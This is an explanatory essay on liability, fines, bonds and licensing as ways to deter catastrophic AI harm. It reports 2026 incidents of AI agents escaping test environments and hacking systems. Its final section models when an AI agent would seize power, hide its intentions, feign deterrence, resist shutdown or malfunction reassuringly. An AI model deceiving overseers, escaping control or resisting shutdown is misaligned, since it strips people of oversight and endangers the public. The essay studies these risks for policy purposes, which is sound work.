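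Trout, who would have the government charge developers a risk-based fee, doubts that courts could find suitable near misses, because harms correlated with uninsurable risks may be hard to identify. Trout also expects the courts' estimates to be improvised, to vary widely and to leave out much of what experts know. The resulting signal would be so indirect and noisy that a firm might do better to hire strong lawyers than to invest in safety. In the example, lawyers who got the award halved would be worth as much to the firm as a precaution that halved the risk of catastrophe.

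In the AXRP interview, Weil argues against charging developers for risk in advance because nobody can yet tell how risky a particular system is before its release. A general tax on large models would not distinguish careful developers from careless ones. If officials could make that distinction, Weil says, they could simply decide which systems to allow.

Trout's fee works better for dangers that give no warning, since the developer pays whether or not there is a near miss. Weil's damages work better when an accident reveals that a system was much more dangerous than the experts believed, because a court can then charge the firm for a risk it has already taken. Trout's regular surveys would also reflect the accident, but that would affect only later fees.

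### Malice, recklessness and the ratio

American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. Recklessness is worse than ordinary carelessness, and Weil expects even ordinary carelessness to be hard to prove against an AI developer when nobody knows which precaution would have made the system safe. Criminal law does punish people for harm they tried and failed to cause, as Weil notes of attempted murder. But an attempt requires intent, and the firm in the clinical trial wanted the system to recruit people honestly.

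The amount of punitive damages is a further obstacle. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003). Curtis Campbell had caused a fatal crash in Utah in 1981. His insurer, State Farm, refused to settle for the policy limit of $50,000, took the case to trial and assured Campbell and his wife that their assets were safe. After a $185,849 judgment against Campbell, the company's lawyer told the couple they might want to put their property up for sale. State Farm eventually paid, but the Campbells sued it for bad faith and fraud. The Utah courts ultimately awarded them $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages.

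The Utah court relied partly on testimony that State Farm hid such conduct so well that it would be punished in at most one case in 50,000. At those odds, the economists' rule for wrongdoers who may escape punishment would have justified far more than $145 million. The Supreme Court overturned the award, holding that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy constitutional due process, and that the limit may be lower when the compensation is substantial. It considered the Utah court's reasons for such a large award irrelevant to whether the amount was reasonable or proportionate to the harm. The Court also said that judges may not use a case to punish a defendant for other people's hypothetical claims.

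In Weil's clinical-trial example, punitive damages would have to be 200 times compensatory damages, or 2,000 times once the court allows for the 10% chance of a near miss. At a ratio of nine to one, the participants' $10 million in compensation would allow at most $90 million in punitive damages. With a 10% chance of having to pay that, the firm would expect to pay $9 million for a risk that costs others $2 billion. Courts do make very large awards, and Galasso and Luo cite a count of 100 American cases with punitive damages of at least $100 million by the end of 2008. At 200 to 1, the award in Weil's example would be $2 billion, 20 times that threshold.

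In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), ten years before *State Farm*, the Supreme Court allowed a much higher ratio in a case about harm that never happened. TXO, an oil and gas company, had agreed to pay Alliance a 22% royalty on a piece of land. It then paid $6,000 for a worthless deed and used it to dispute Alliance's rights, hoping to renegotiate the royalty. Alliance lost only the $19,000 it spent defending itself in court, but the jury added $10 million in punitive damages, a ratio of 526 to 1. The plurality opinion upheld the award partly because Alliance could have lost millions of dollars. By Alliance's estimate, the land could have produced $22.5 million to $37.5 million in revenue, so its royalties would have been about $5 million to $8 million. The punitive damages were at most about twice that potential loss.

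Shernoff's *Punishing Patterns of Misconduct*, a law firm's account of the case, quotes an example even closer to a near miss. A man fires a gun into a crowd and by chance breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. A $10 penalty would plainly be too small.

*State Farm* kept potential harm in the test, so a plaintiff in an AI case could rely on *TXO*. But the test concerns potential harm to the plaintiff. TXO was trying to take Alliance's own royalties, while almost all the victims of an AI catastrophe would be people outside the lawsuit. TXO also acted in bad faith, as part of a wider pattern of fraud, which is quite different from underestimating a 0.2% risk, as an AI developer might.

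Weil argues that the malice requirement makes little sense if the purpose is deterrence, because compensation alone can be too small a penalty whatever the firm's motives. State courts could drop the requirement, but Weil does not expect them to, and notes that they did not adopt Polinsky and Shavell's better-known argument for basing punitive damages on the chance of escaping liability. A legislature could change state law directly. A statute would also warn firms in advance of what they might owe, and Weil thinks this could meet much of the Supreme Court's concern about due process. Fair warning was a large part of that concern, but the Court also objected to awards out of proportion to the harm, and a statute might not resolve that objection.

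### Courts, legislatures and Weil's later work

The proposal remains outside the mainstream of American AI law. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* reports that one tracker counts nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. They include suits by a pastor who blames ChatGPT's medical advice for a pulmonary embolism and a father who says that Google's Gemini coached his son through violent "missions" that ended in suicide. In a similar case about a teenager's suicide, a federal court in Florida let the claims against Character Technologies go ahead and treated its chatbot as a product, according to Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*. Such cases could establish when a developer is liable, but they concern injuries to particular people and do not require a jury to put a dollar value on a catastrophe.

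The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, is still drafting principles on civil liability for AI. Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* explains that the institute chose to write forward-looking principles because so few AI cases had been decided.

Several legislative proposals would extend liability without imposing damages for near misses. The US Senate's AI LEAD Act bill would apply ordinary product liability to AI systems (Stone, 2026, *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?*). A Michigan bill would allow punitive damages only for harm that chatbots do to minors, according to *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk*.

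Other proposals set special rules for catastrophes themselves. A model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable if their models caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. The 100 injured participants in Weil's clinical trial would fall below that threshold. The bill would mainly strengthen deterrence of larger disasters whose damages a developer could still afford.

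An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would instead protect developers from liability for harms on a similar scale if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). As of 3 August, Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) did not list it among enacted laws, though it did list New York's RAISE Act and a different Illinois act on AI safety measures.

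Weil has kept the near-miss idea while working on more modest legislation. In a February 2026 talk, announced in Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Weil still combined strict liability and compulsory insurance with punitive damages for uninsurable risks. But the Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, described in *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025), deals with harm that has actually occurred. It would make the developer liable if an AI system does something that would be a civil wrong if a person did it, and neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended or could have foreseen it. Weil's example is a system that secretly steals people's identities after a user tells it to start a profitable internet business. Weil has worked on similar legislation in New York.

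When American legislatures change liability law, Weil says in the AXRP interview, they almost always make it harder to sue. Weil still hopes that if legislatures ever seriously consider banning or pausing the largest models, making developers pay for the risks they create will look moderate by comparison.

Timing also favours legislation over waiting for the courts. Judges can only decide the cases that reach them, as Weil explains in The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, and cannot announce beforehand how they will treat a near miss. If AI advances quickly, developers could make their most dangerous decisions before the first such case is over.

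## Licences, bonds and penalties for breaking safety rules

Under Weil's proposal, a court can award punitive damages only after a near miss, and some dangerous systems may never produce one. Lawmakers can address this by penalising an earlier act, such as releasing a model without testing it. A regulator can then collect the penalty while the firm is still solvent and the courts are still open, whether or not the model ever harms anyone.

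### Smaller penalties for earlier acts

Penalising the act itself also deters people with fewer assets, because the penalty can be smaller. Shavell imagines an act that benefits someone by 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. If the state penalises the person only when harm occurs, it can deter only people who own at least 500, because a 10% chance of losing 500 cancels the benefit of 50. If it penalises the act every time, it can deter anyone who owns at least 50.

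The same reasoning applies to the $50 billion firm that refused a $1 billion precaution. Under strict liability, the precaution would have been worth its cost to the firm only if it had $200 billion to lose. Suppose instead that a rule requires the precaution and the fine for skipping it is slightly more than $1 billion. If inspectors always catch a breach, the firm will comply. If they catch only one breach in four, the fine has to exceed $4 billion, which the firm could still pay.

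To deter a firm from breaking a safety rule, a fine only has to exceed what the firm saves by breaking it, however large the possible catastrophe. But someone has to decide, before any accident, which precautions to require.

### Who knows, who can pay, who gets sued and what it costs

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability with regulation on four criteria: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Shavell found that practice broadly fits these criteria. Courts mostly deal with ordinary accidents, while regulators directly control activities that seriously threaten health or the environment.

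Liability usually has the advantage over regulation where knowledge is concerned, because it leaves decisions about care to the people who understand the activity. Regulators therefore tend to require only precautions that are plainly worthwhile. In Shavell's example, they require a hotel to install sprinklers but do not tell it how much wood to keep in the basement. AI developers know their own models better than officials do, but they may still misjudge the chance of a catastrophe, which nobody has seen happen. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn of something like a winner's curse, in which the companies that push ahead most eagerly are those that think their models safest, however irrationally. If ten developers make honest but rough estimates of the same danger, the most optimistic one may release its model first.

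Regulation has an advantage over liability when whoever causes the harm may be unable to pay for it. Shavell's examples are a fire in a crowded cinema and an accident at a nuclear plant, either of which could cost far more than the owner has. An AI catastrophe is, almost by definition, another such case.

The case for regulation is also stronger when victims cannot trace a harm to its source, because whoever caused it may escape a lawsuit. A cancer that appears decades after a nuclear leak could have many other causes. A sudden disaster might be easier to trace, because so many people would investigate it, but no one could sue if it closed the courts. Even when victims can sue, van der Merwe and colleagues note, judges sometimes limit a company's liability because an "enormous" bill seems unfair.

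Liability normally has a large advantage in administrative cost, because courts act only when harm occurs. Shavell suggests that courts would plausibly face at least a thousand times as many cases if they had to judge dangerous acts as well as harms. That is a good reason not to have inspectors monitor every driver. But only a handful of companies build frontier AI models, so inspecting them all would cost little compared with the harm at stake.

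Overall, these criteria favour regulation for catastrophic risks, though the regulator's limited knowledge remains a serious problem.

### Why one standard fits badly but may still be better

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), each firm knows how much harm it could do, but the regulator knows only the range across all firms. It therefore has to set the same standard for everyone. The best single standard is the level of care that would suit a firm of average danger, so safer firms spend too much on care and more dangerous firms spend too little.

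Suppose firm A could cause $100 billion of harm and firm B $700 billion. Each firm's chance of a disaster is 0.25% divided by its safety spending in billions of dollars, so spending $1 billion leaves a 0.25% risk and spending $0.5 billion leaves a 0.5% risk. Total cost in the table means both firms' safety spending plus the expected harm.

| Arrangement | A spends | B spends | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
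| Ideal | $0.50 billion | $1.32 billion | $3.65 billion |
| Standard of $1 billion for both | $1.00 billion | $1.00 billion | $4.00 billion |
| Strict liability, each firm owns $50 billion | $0.35 billion | $0.35 billion | $6.36 billion |
| Strict liability, firms can pay in full but victims win only half the time | $0.35 billion | $0.94 billion | $3.87 billion |
| The same liability plus a standard of $0.5 billion | $0.50 billion | $0.94 billion | $3.81 billion |

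When the firms can pay, the best arrangement combines regulation and liability. Because the fear of lawsuits makes firm B spend more than the standard requires, the regulator can lower the standard to $0.5 billion, which no longer forces firm A to overspend. When each firm owns only $50 billion, liability adds nothing to the $1 billion standard, since neither firm would voluntarily spend that much. This matches Shavell's general result that regulation alone is best if firms have few enough assets or are unlikely enough to face a lawsuit.

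The standard does well here because the regulator is right about the average danger. If the regulator underestimated the possible harm a hundredfold, the standard would require only $0.1 billion of safety spending, and the total cost would be $20.2 billion. Liability would then be useful even against the firms with $50 billion, because it would lead each to spend $0.35 billion. So a legislature that doubts its regulator has a reason to keep liability, even for harms that no firm could fully pay for.

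### A fine, a deposit and a locked gate

Governments can enforce a safety rule in several ways, which depend on the actor's choices to different degrees.

A fine for breaking a safety rule is a threat. Inspectors have to discover the breach, and an authority then has to collect the money. Penalising the breach rather than the harm gives them more time, but they may still not finish before a catastrophe.

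With a bond, the regulator or a custodian already holds the money, so the firm cannot spend it, hide it in a subsidiary or lose it in a bankruptcy before the regulator acts. This makes the penalty easier to collect, but the bond still deters only by threatening a loss. Someone has to notice the breach and declare the bond forfeited, and the firm has to want the money back enough to comply. A company that expects its unapproved system to earn $100 billion may be willing to give up a $10 billion deposit.

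A bond's terms can reduce the need for anyone to act afterwards. If the custodian returns the money only when the firm proves that it followed the rule, the firm loses its deposit even if the regulator no longer exists. However, the loss has to matter to the firm at that point, and it would not if a catastrophe had killed the firm's owners or a success had put them in control of the economy.

A licence requirement can deter an activity by threatening punishment, or it can physically prevent it. If a developer can physically train a model without permission, a licensing law only adds another rule that it can break and be punished for. The authority can prevent the activity if it controls something the activity needs. Shavell gives the examples of officials locking the doors of a power plant and a tollgate that keeps oversized vehicles out of a tunnel.

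For AI, a physical barrier might be a lock that prevents a data centre from starting a very large training run until the regulator supplies an electronic key. The lock would stop reckless developers as well as careful ones. But it would cover only the chips behind it, so a developer could use unregistered chips, and a thief could copy a finished model and run it elsewhere. A physical barrier therefore depends on being reliable rather than on people wanting to avoid a penalty. A regulator could also fine people who try to tamper with the lock.

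### The race between detection and catastrophe

A fine or a bond fails if the breach causes a catastrophe before anyone discovers it. Suppose a firm secretly runs a forbidden system. Inspectors discover such breaches at an average rate d, and the system causes a catastrophe at an average rate c. If both rates are constant and independent, the probability that detection comes first is

d / (d + c).

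In any short interval, the chance of detection is proportional to d and the chance of a catastrophe is proportional to c. The odds that detection comes first are therefore d to c.

If inspectors need six months on average to detect a violation and the catastrophe takes 18, they detect it first 75% of the time. If the catastrophe takes only one month, the figure drops to 14%. To cancel a gain of $1 billion, the fine would therefore have to be about $1.33 billion in the slow case and $7 billion in the fast one.

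Inspectors can improve their chance of being first by detecting breaches faster. Against a system that takes a month on average, cutting the average detection time from six months to three raises that chance from 14% to 25%. To be first 90% of the time, they would have to detect the breach within three to four days on average. Periodic audits would be too slow for that, so the regulator would need continuous monitoring.

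Constant rates are a simplification. If the catastrophe came exactly 18 months after the breach, inspectors with an average delay of six months would be in time about 95% of the time instead of 75%. If it came one month after, they would be in time only about 15% of the time. Knowing the timing in advance therefore helps little when the catastrophe comes soon after the breach.

These figures apply to a system that is certain to cause a catastrophe unless someone stops it. Most careless firms take a smaller risk. Suppose that a forbidden system has a 1% chance of being this dangerous and is otherwise harmless, and that inspectors eventually discover every breach that doesn't end in catastrophe. Even if a dangerous system takes one month on average to cause a catastrophe and inspectors take six to discover it, the firm has a better than 99% chance of being fined. The fine can therefore deter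 this firm, although it would probably come too late to stop the system in the 1% case.

The main advantage of penalising the breach is that the fine falls mostly in the 99% of cases without a catastrophe, when the courts are open and the firm still has money. Damages for the catastrophe itself would fall only in the other 1%, where collecting them is hardest. The advantage disappears if the actor breaks the rule because it expects and wants the dangerous outcome. That actor does face odds of 14%.

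### Tan's collateral

Tan applies the idea of a bond to the race between two states to deploy AGI. Before deployment, the leader would place money in escrow, an account run by an independent custodian, or in a catastrophe bond. Only the leader could lose this money, so the bond makes deploying first more expensive. The prospect of ruin does not affect the decision to lead, because both states would share it.

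As before, V is the value of the prize, I the cost of deployment, π the probability that the AGI is safe, and D the cost of ruin to each state. Let B be the bond. If the winner takes the whole prize, the leader's expected payoff becomes

π × V − (1 − π) × (D + B) − I,

while the follower's is still −(1 − π) × D. Subtracting one from the other removes D but leaves B, so leading is better only when the prize is worth more than

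(I + (1 − π) × B) / π.

A planner who counted both states' losses would wait for a prize of (I + 2 × (1 − π) × D) / π. The two thresholds are equal when B is 2D, so the bond must be twice the cost of ruin to one state. In the earlier example, deployment cost 10, the chance of safety was 80% and ruin cost each state 100. A bond of 200 raises the threshold from 12.5 to the social optimum of 62.5.

In this formula, the leader loses the bond only if the AGI proves unsafe, so B is multiplied by (1 − π). In Tan's text, however, the leader forfeits the bond for any deployment without independent safety certification, whether or not anything goes wrong. Under that rule, a leader who deploys an uncertified system is certain to lose B, so the threshold becomes (I + B) / π.

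| Bond | Threshold if lost only when the AGI is unsafe | Threshold if lost for any uncertified deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 15 | 25 |
| 40 | 22.5 | 62.5 |
| 200 | 62.5 | 262.5 |

Under the terms in the text, a bond of 40 deters as well as a bond of 200, because the required amount is the two states' expected loss from ruin, 2 × (1 − π) × D, rather than their full loss. Shavell's point about penalising acts applies here too, and it makes Tan's proposal more practical than the formula suggests.

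The formula also brings back the original problem, because the penalty depends on ruin having occurred. Tan rejects that arrangement in the text because nobody would be alive to pay. The leader pays a bond in advance, but if ruin means extinction, losing that money adds little to the harm the leader would already suffer.

Forfeiture for uncertified deployment depends instead on the certifier. If the certifier approved a system with an 80% chance of being safe, the leader would keep its bond and the threshold would fall back to 12.5. So the certifier has to be able to identify such systems and refuse them. Tan accepts that the scheme cannot work without safety checks that outsiders can audit.

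Tan also accepts that nobody could post a bond of 2D when D is the cost of global ruin, and recommends the rule mainly for severe but survivable disasters. A smaller bond still helps, as the table shows, but Tan concedes that a leader may rationally forfeit even a large one in exchange for total strategic dominance. Tan also assumes a regulator that can make the racers pay in advance, but the racers are states, and no authority has that power over both the United States and China. A national government could require bonds from companies within its own country.

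### Whether courts or regulators should lead

Writers on AI law disagree about which of these instruments to prefer. Van der Merwe and colleagues give regulation the leading role and treat tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, as a supplement. They would probably choose regulation if they could have only one, partly because a firm's limited assets restrict the damages it can pay. Lawsuits can also take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and most viable claims settle before a judge can use them to make new law. Some harms, such as election interference, do not fit into a lawsuit for injury or property damage.

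They also worry that liability for negligence could discourage firms from studying their own models. A firm that investigates a danger creates records that a plaintiff may later use against it. A legislature could remove this disincentive by requiring such investigations, or by treating them as evidence that the firm was careful.

Weil thinks liability should be the main policy tool, ahead of safety rules. Officials understand frontier AI less well than the companies do, so some of their rules will be too strict and others too lax. When a rule is clearly worth its cost, Weil expects developers to do what it requires without being ordered to, if they expect to pay for the harm they cause.

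Weil also argues that rules are good at spreading known precautions but bad at producing new ones. This matters for AI because nobody knows how to make it safe at every level of capability. Nuclear regulators knew how to make a reactor safe, though in Weil's account their rules almost entirely stifled the industry after 1974. Weil believes that no set of rules could ensure AI safety short of a worldwide ban on models above some level of capability. Strict liability, by contrast, rewards a company for any discovery that reduces the harm it expects to pay for.

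This is a good objection to a fixed list of precautions, but a weaker one to a licence that a developer receives only after showing that its system is safe, because that developer also gains from finding new ways to show safety. Weil's claim that firms would take worthwhile precautions anyway holds only for risks of harm that they can be made to pay for; the $50 billion firm refused a precaution worth five times its cost.

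Both sides see a use for the other's approach. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that courts can adapt faster than a rulebook when technology changes quickly, and that an industry may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. Courts also often treat a breach of a safety rule as evidence of negligence, so the prospect of damages gives firms another reason to comply. Van der Merwe and colleagues are wary of laws that would protect a company from lawsuits whenever it had followed the rules, because the company would then have little reason to do more than the rules required.

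Weil would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, and he also accepts some direct regulation. For example, a company may be unable to protect its models from a foreign government's hackers, so he suggests security rules backed by government help. Open release is another area where he accepts regulation. If Meta published a model that helped Chinese laboratories catch up, and OpenAI then hurried and caused an accident, no court would plausibly hold Meta liable.

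Weil adds that liability does not produce enough safety research, because one developer pays for a discovery that helps them all. Prizes and public subsidies would address this problem better than lawsuits.

Most of the disagreement concerns ordinary AI accidents, where either liability or rules that apply before harm occurs could work, and the question is which makes fewer mistakes. Liability does little to deter a catastrophe that comes without warning shots. Rules that apply beforehand may also fail, but they at least have a chance to work.

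### The law at the end of 2026

The European Union has gone furthest in penalising conduct rather than harm. Under its AI Act, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, biological incidents and AI acting outside human control (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). They must also document their safety tests and report serious incidents (KultureGeek, *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*, 2026).

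The European Commission can fine a developer that fails to meet these duties up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, August 2026).

A fine of 3% of annual sales is large by the standards of most regulators, but it may be less than a firm saves by breaking the rule. In the running example, a fine of $1 billion would make the precaution worthwhile, but only a firm with annual sales of about $33 billion or more could be fined that much. Losing access to the European market could cost a firm much more. It would also keep the model from customers in Europe, but it would not stop the developer from running the same model on its own computers in California.

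American states have focused on transparency. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 2027, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Neither law requires a licence to release a model. The penalties are tiny compared with a $1 billion precaution, although a public finding that a company had ignored its own safety plan might also hurt its reputation with customers and its defence in later lawsuits.

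In 2023, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that called for an independent body to license advanced AI models. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in 2025, would bar companies from deploying the most advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme. Companies that broke this rule would face penalties of at least $1 million a day. If a court imposed only the minimum, the penalties would take 1,000 days to equal a $1 billion gain from avoiding the tests.

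Congress has been slow to pass such laws. In August 2026, Axios described the Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent, as the main federal law specifically on AI. In Europe, a separate directive on defective products, due to apply from December 2026, will make it easier for people to claim compensation for harm from commercial AI software.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

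Days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack in July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents involving its model Claude. KultureGeek reports that a configuration error at Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, had given Claude access to the real internet when it should have been in a simulation. Claude got into three organisations' systems using fairly simple methods, such as exploiting weak passwords.

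Weil would punish near misses like these according to the catastrophe they might have caused. The European inquiry instead concerns the companies' conduct. The Commission has asked how many incidents there were, whether they affected European companies and how the developers have since changed their risk assessments. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Officially, it had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

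The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act exempts some research and both companies' systems were being tested when they escaped. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Whether the exemption applies matters for catastrophic risk, because a dangerous system might escape before its developer releases it, and a law that applied only after release would not cover that case.

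American authorities are working with older laws. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in October 2026 in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. More than a dozen state attorneys general have also asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios, which suggests they may examine it under consumer protection, privacy or computer crime laws.

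The Commission learned of the European incidents quickly because the companies reported them. Officials told The Indian Express that both companies had done so before the incidents became public. A company that expected a heavy fine might be less willing to report an incident, so a regulator that relies on such reports has to punish concealment more severely than the incident itself.

The rest of the process has been slower. The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November, four months after OpenAI's disclosure, and by early December it had fined neither of them. Such delays make it more likely that a catastrophe will happen before the fine. If detection takes six months on average, proceedings another 12 and the catastrophe 18, the chance that the fine comes first is 45%. A regulator that could order the company to stop as soon as it detected the breach would have a 75% chance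 of acting before the catastrophe.

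## One-shot decisive opportunities and the payoff-maximising agent

Fines, forfeited bonds and damages deter an actor only if they can still be enforced against it after the act. Some acts, if they succeed, put the actor permanently beyond enforcement. A coup is an old example. Newer ones would be an AI system that moved itself onto computers nobody else controlled and became too powerful to remove, or a company that used such a system to take over its own government. A decisive opportunity is a one-time chance to carry out an act of this kind.

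Whether a threat can stop an agent from taking a one-shot decisive opportunity depends partly on what motivates the agent. Many people obey the law out of habit or conscience. A payoff-maximising agent chooses the act with the highest expected payoff and gives the law no weight beyond the consequences of breaking it, so only the penalty can deter it.

### The odds at which an attempt pays

Let π now be the probability that the attempt succeeds. Success is worth V to the agent, and nobody can punish it afterwards. Failure brings a penalty that costs the agent S. If the agent lets the opportunity pass and carries on lawfully, it gets C. For an agent that is neutral about risk, the attempt is worth π × V − (1 − π) × S, so the agent holds back if

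π × V − (1 − π) × S ≤ C.

Adding S to both sides gives π × (V + S) ≤ C + S, and therefore

π ≤ (C + S) / (V + S).

The right-hand side is the highest chance of success at which the penalty still deters. The coup plotters discussed earlier faced the same calculation with C equal to zero. C is 10 throughout the table.

| Value of success (V) | Penalty for failure (S) | Highest chance of success at which the agent holds back |
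|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | About 50% |
| 100,000 | 100 | About 0.11% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% |

Raising the penalty tenfold helps a great deal when success is worth 1,000, but when success is worth 100,000, the agent will still make any attempt with a better than 1% chance of working. Real penalties are limited because an enforcer can take away only what the agent has. As V grows, a limited penalty therefore deters only attempts that are less and less likely to work.

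Under the same condition, the smallest penalty that deters at a given chance of success π is (π × V − C) / (1 − π). With V at 1,000 and C at 10, the penalty must be 980 when the chance of success is 50%, 8,900 at 90%, 98,000 at 99% and 989,000 at 99.9%. If success is certain and worth more than carrying on lawfully, no penalty is large enough, even if the courts work perfectly, because they can penalise the agent only if it fails.

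S is the average loss from a failed attempt, including attempts that nobody notices. If enforcers catch only half of all failed attempts, a penalty of 100 counts as 50, and the threshold in the first row drops from 10% to 5.7%.

The threshold also depends on C, the value the agent places on its best harmless alternative. In the online discussion of *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, one reader guesses that this value would be close to zero for an AI system whose values differ from ours. In the first row, that would lower the threshold only to 9.1%. But if the agent expects the penalty whatever it does, C is −100 and the threshold is zero, so any chance of success is worth taking.

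Carlsmith divides the choice in much the same way in the second essay of a 2025 series on the alignment problem. "Ambition" corresponds to V, "failure aversion" to S and "non-rogue satisfaction" to C. Carlsmith adds a fourth factor, inhibition, the agent's dislike of what it would have to do along the way. An employee with an even chance of getting away with stealing $10 million might refuse because the theft would involve lying. Inhibition counts against the attempt whether or not it succeeds, so unlike a penalty for failure, it can hold an agent back even when success is certain.

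### Modest prizes

A weak threat can be enough to deter a violation when success is only a little better than complying. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that have agreed to restrain their AI development, either of which might secretly push ahead. For the country that is behind, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 and getting caught is worth 1.0. A 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to deter it, which implies that getting away with a violation is worth about 3.2. If getting away with it were worth 100, the chance of being caught in time would have to be more than 98%.

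Inspectors who take 31 months on average to find a violation have about a 32% chance of catching a country within the 12 months it needs to break out. That chance is enough to deter the country, but if it cheated anyway, it would succeed about 68% of the time. To hold a determined cheat's chance of success to 10%, inspectors would have to find the violation in about five months on average. An enforcer that relies on deterrence is therefore at risk if it has misjudged what the other side wants.

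In the nuclear standoff that Tan contrasts with the AI race, the prize needed to justify a first strike shrinks as the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons grows. If an attacker loses 10 by mounting the strike and a further 1,000 if the enemy retaliates, then at a 10% chance of success it gains on average only when the prize is worth more than 9,100. That threshold falls to about 122 at a 90% chance and about 20 at 99%, because retaliation becomes unlikely, even though it would be just as severe.

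### Why a clean record is weak evidence

Most trust between people who don't know each other well comes from repeated dealings. Suppose a supplier earns 10 a month from a customer and could cheat once for 50, after which the customer would leave. If the business has a 95% chance of continuing each month, honest dealing earns an expected total of 200, so even a supplier that doesn't value honesty has reason to stay honest. But if cheating would bring in 1,000 and the supplier would never need a customer again, it would earn more by cheating.

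The customer can't tell from the supplier's record whether it would cheat if it stood to gain, and the same problem arises with AI agents. Suppose an observer thinks an AI agent is equally likely to be loyal or calculating. A loyal agent always behaves well, and a calculating one does so whenever misconduct wouldn't benefit it. After a thousand trouble-free tasks in which misconduct offered no benefit, the observer should still put the chances at 50–50, because either kind of agent would have behaved well.

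Calculating agents make mistakes, so a clean record is some evidence of loyalty. If such an agent misjudged its chances and gave itself away in 1% of tasks, it would have only a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks undetected. The observer could then be 73% confident that an agent with a clean record was loyal. But if the agent made only one mistake in 10,000 tasks, the observer's confidence would barely rise from 50%, so a clean record is least informative about the most capable agents. It is still good evidence of how an agent will behave on ordinary tasks, where it will go on needing its customers.

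*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from a 2014 book, calls the change in behaviour a "treacherous turn". In Bostrom's story, self-driving vehicles and military robots cause accidents at first, and better software reduces them. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in a closed environment. It behaves better as it becomes more intelligent, so they let it out. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning and starts to remake the world according to its own goals.

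The Alignment Forum's page *Treacherous Turn* explains that a weak agent does best by coordinating and trading with others, while a strong one can take what it wants by force and resist attempts to shut it down. An agent can shift from cooperating to attacking without any change in its goals. With the figures in the first row of the table, the same agent cooperates when its chance of success is 5% and attacks when it is 15%.

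The agent may also hide its intentions while it waits. Bostrom imagines an AI system with the goal "make the project's sponsor happy". It gives helpful answers and earns money until it realises it could achieve the goal more reliably by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. If the sponsor could still intervene, the system might conceal the idea until nobody could stop it.

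An agent that is waiting for a better chance can easily look deterred. Suppose it expects its chance of success to rise to 90% next year. With V at 1,000 and S at 100, waiting is worth 890, while permanently acting lawfully is worth 10. The agent would then pass up an 80% chance today, and its overseers might think the penalty had deterred it.

### What an AI agent has to lose

As Kolt argues in *Governing AI Agents* (2026), AI agents do not by default explicitly value money or personal freedom, so it is unclear how fines or imprisonment could deter them. Some may not care about their reputation either. If an agent loses nothing by failing, S is zero and the threshold falls to C / V, which is 1% instead of 10% in the first row of the table.

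Developers could try to build agents that care about money or freedom, but Kolt warns that this could backfire. An agent that wanted money would have a conflict of interest with the person it worked for, which is the problem the law of agency tries to solve. An agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off. Kolt also points out that AI agents often cause harm through incompetence, which incentives can't fix.

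An agent can have something to lose without valuing it for its own sake. An AI system whose only goal is to finish a research project needs computers, electricity and time. It couldn't finish the project without them, so the threat of shutdown could deter it. The same need makes the system dangerous, because it also gives the system a reason to disable anyone who can shut it down.

For other agents, shutdown may not count as a loss. Bostrom describes an AI system that expects its programmers to replace it with another that has a similar goal. The first system might accept shutdown, or even malfunction in a reassuring way so that the engineers trust its successor more. Deterring such a system would require threatening to give its successors a different goal.

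### An agent that serves its principal faithfully

So far the agent has had its own aims, but an AI agent might instead do exactly what its principal wants. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that this is also dangerous. A system that pursues the wrong goals might take power from humanity, but people with a near-monopoly on a powerful, obedient system could use it to take power themselves. They could hardly do this with a system that didn't do what they wanted.

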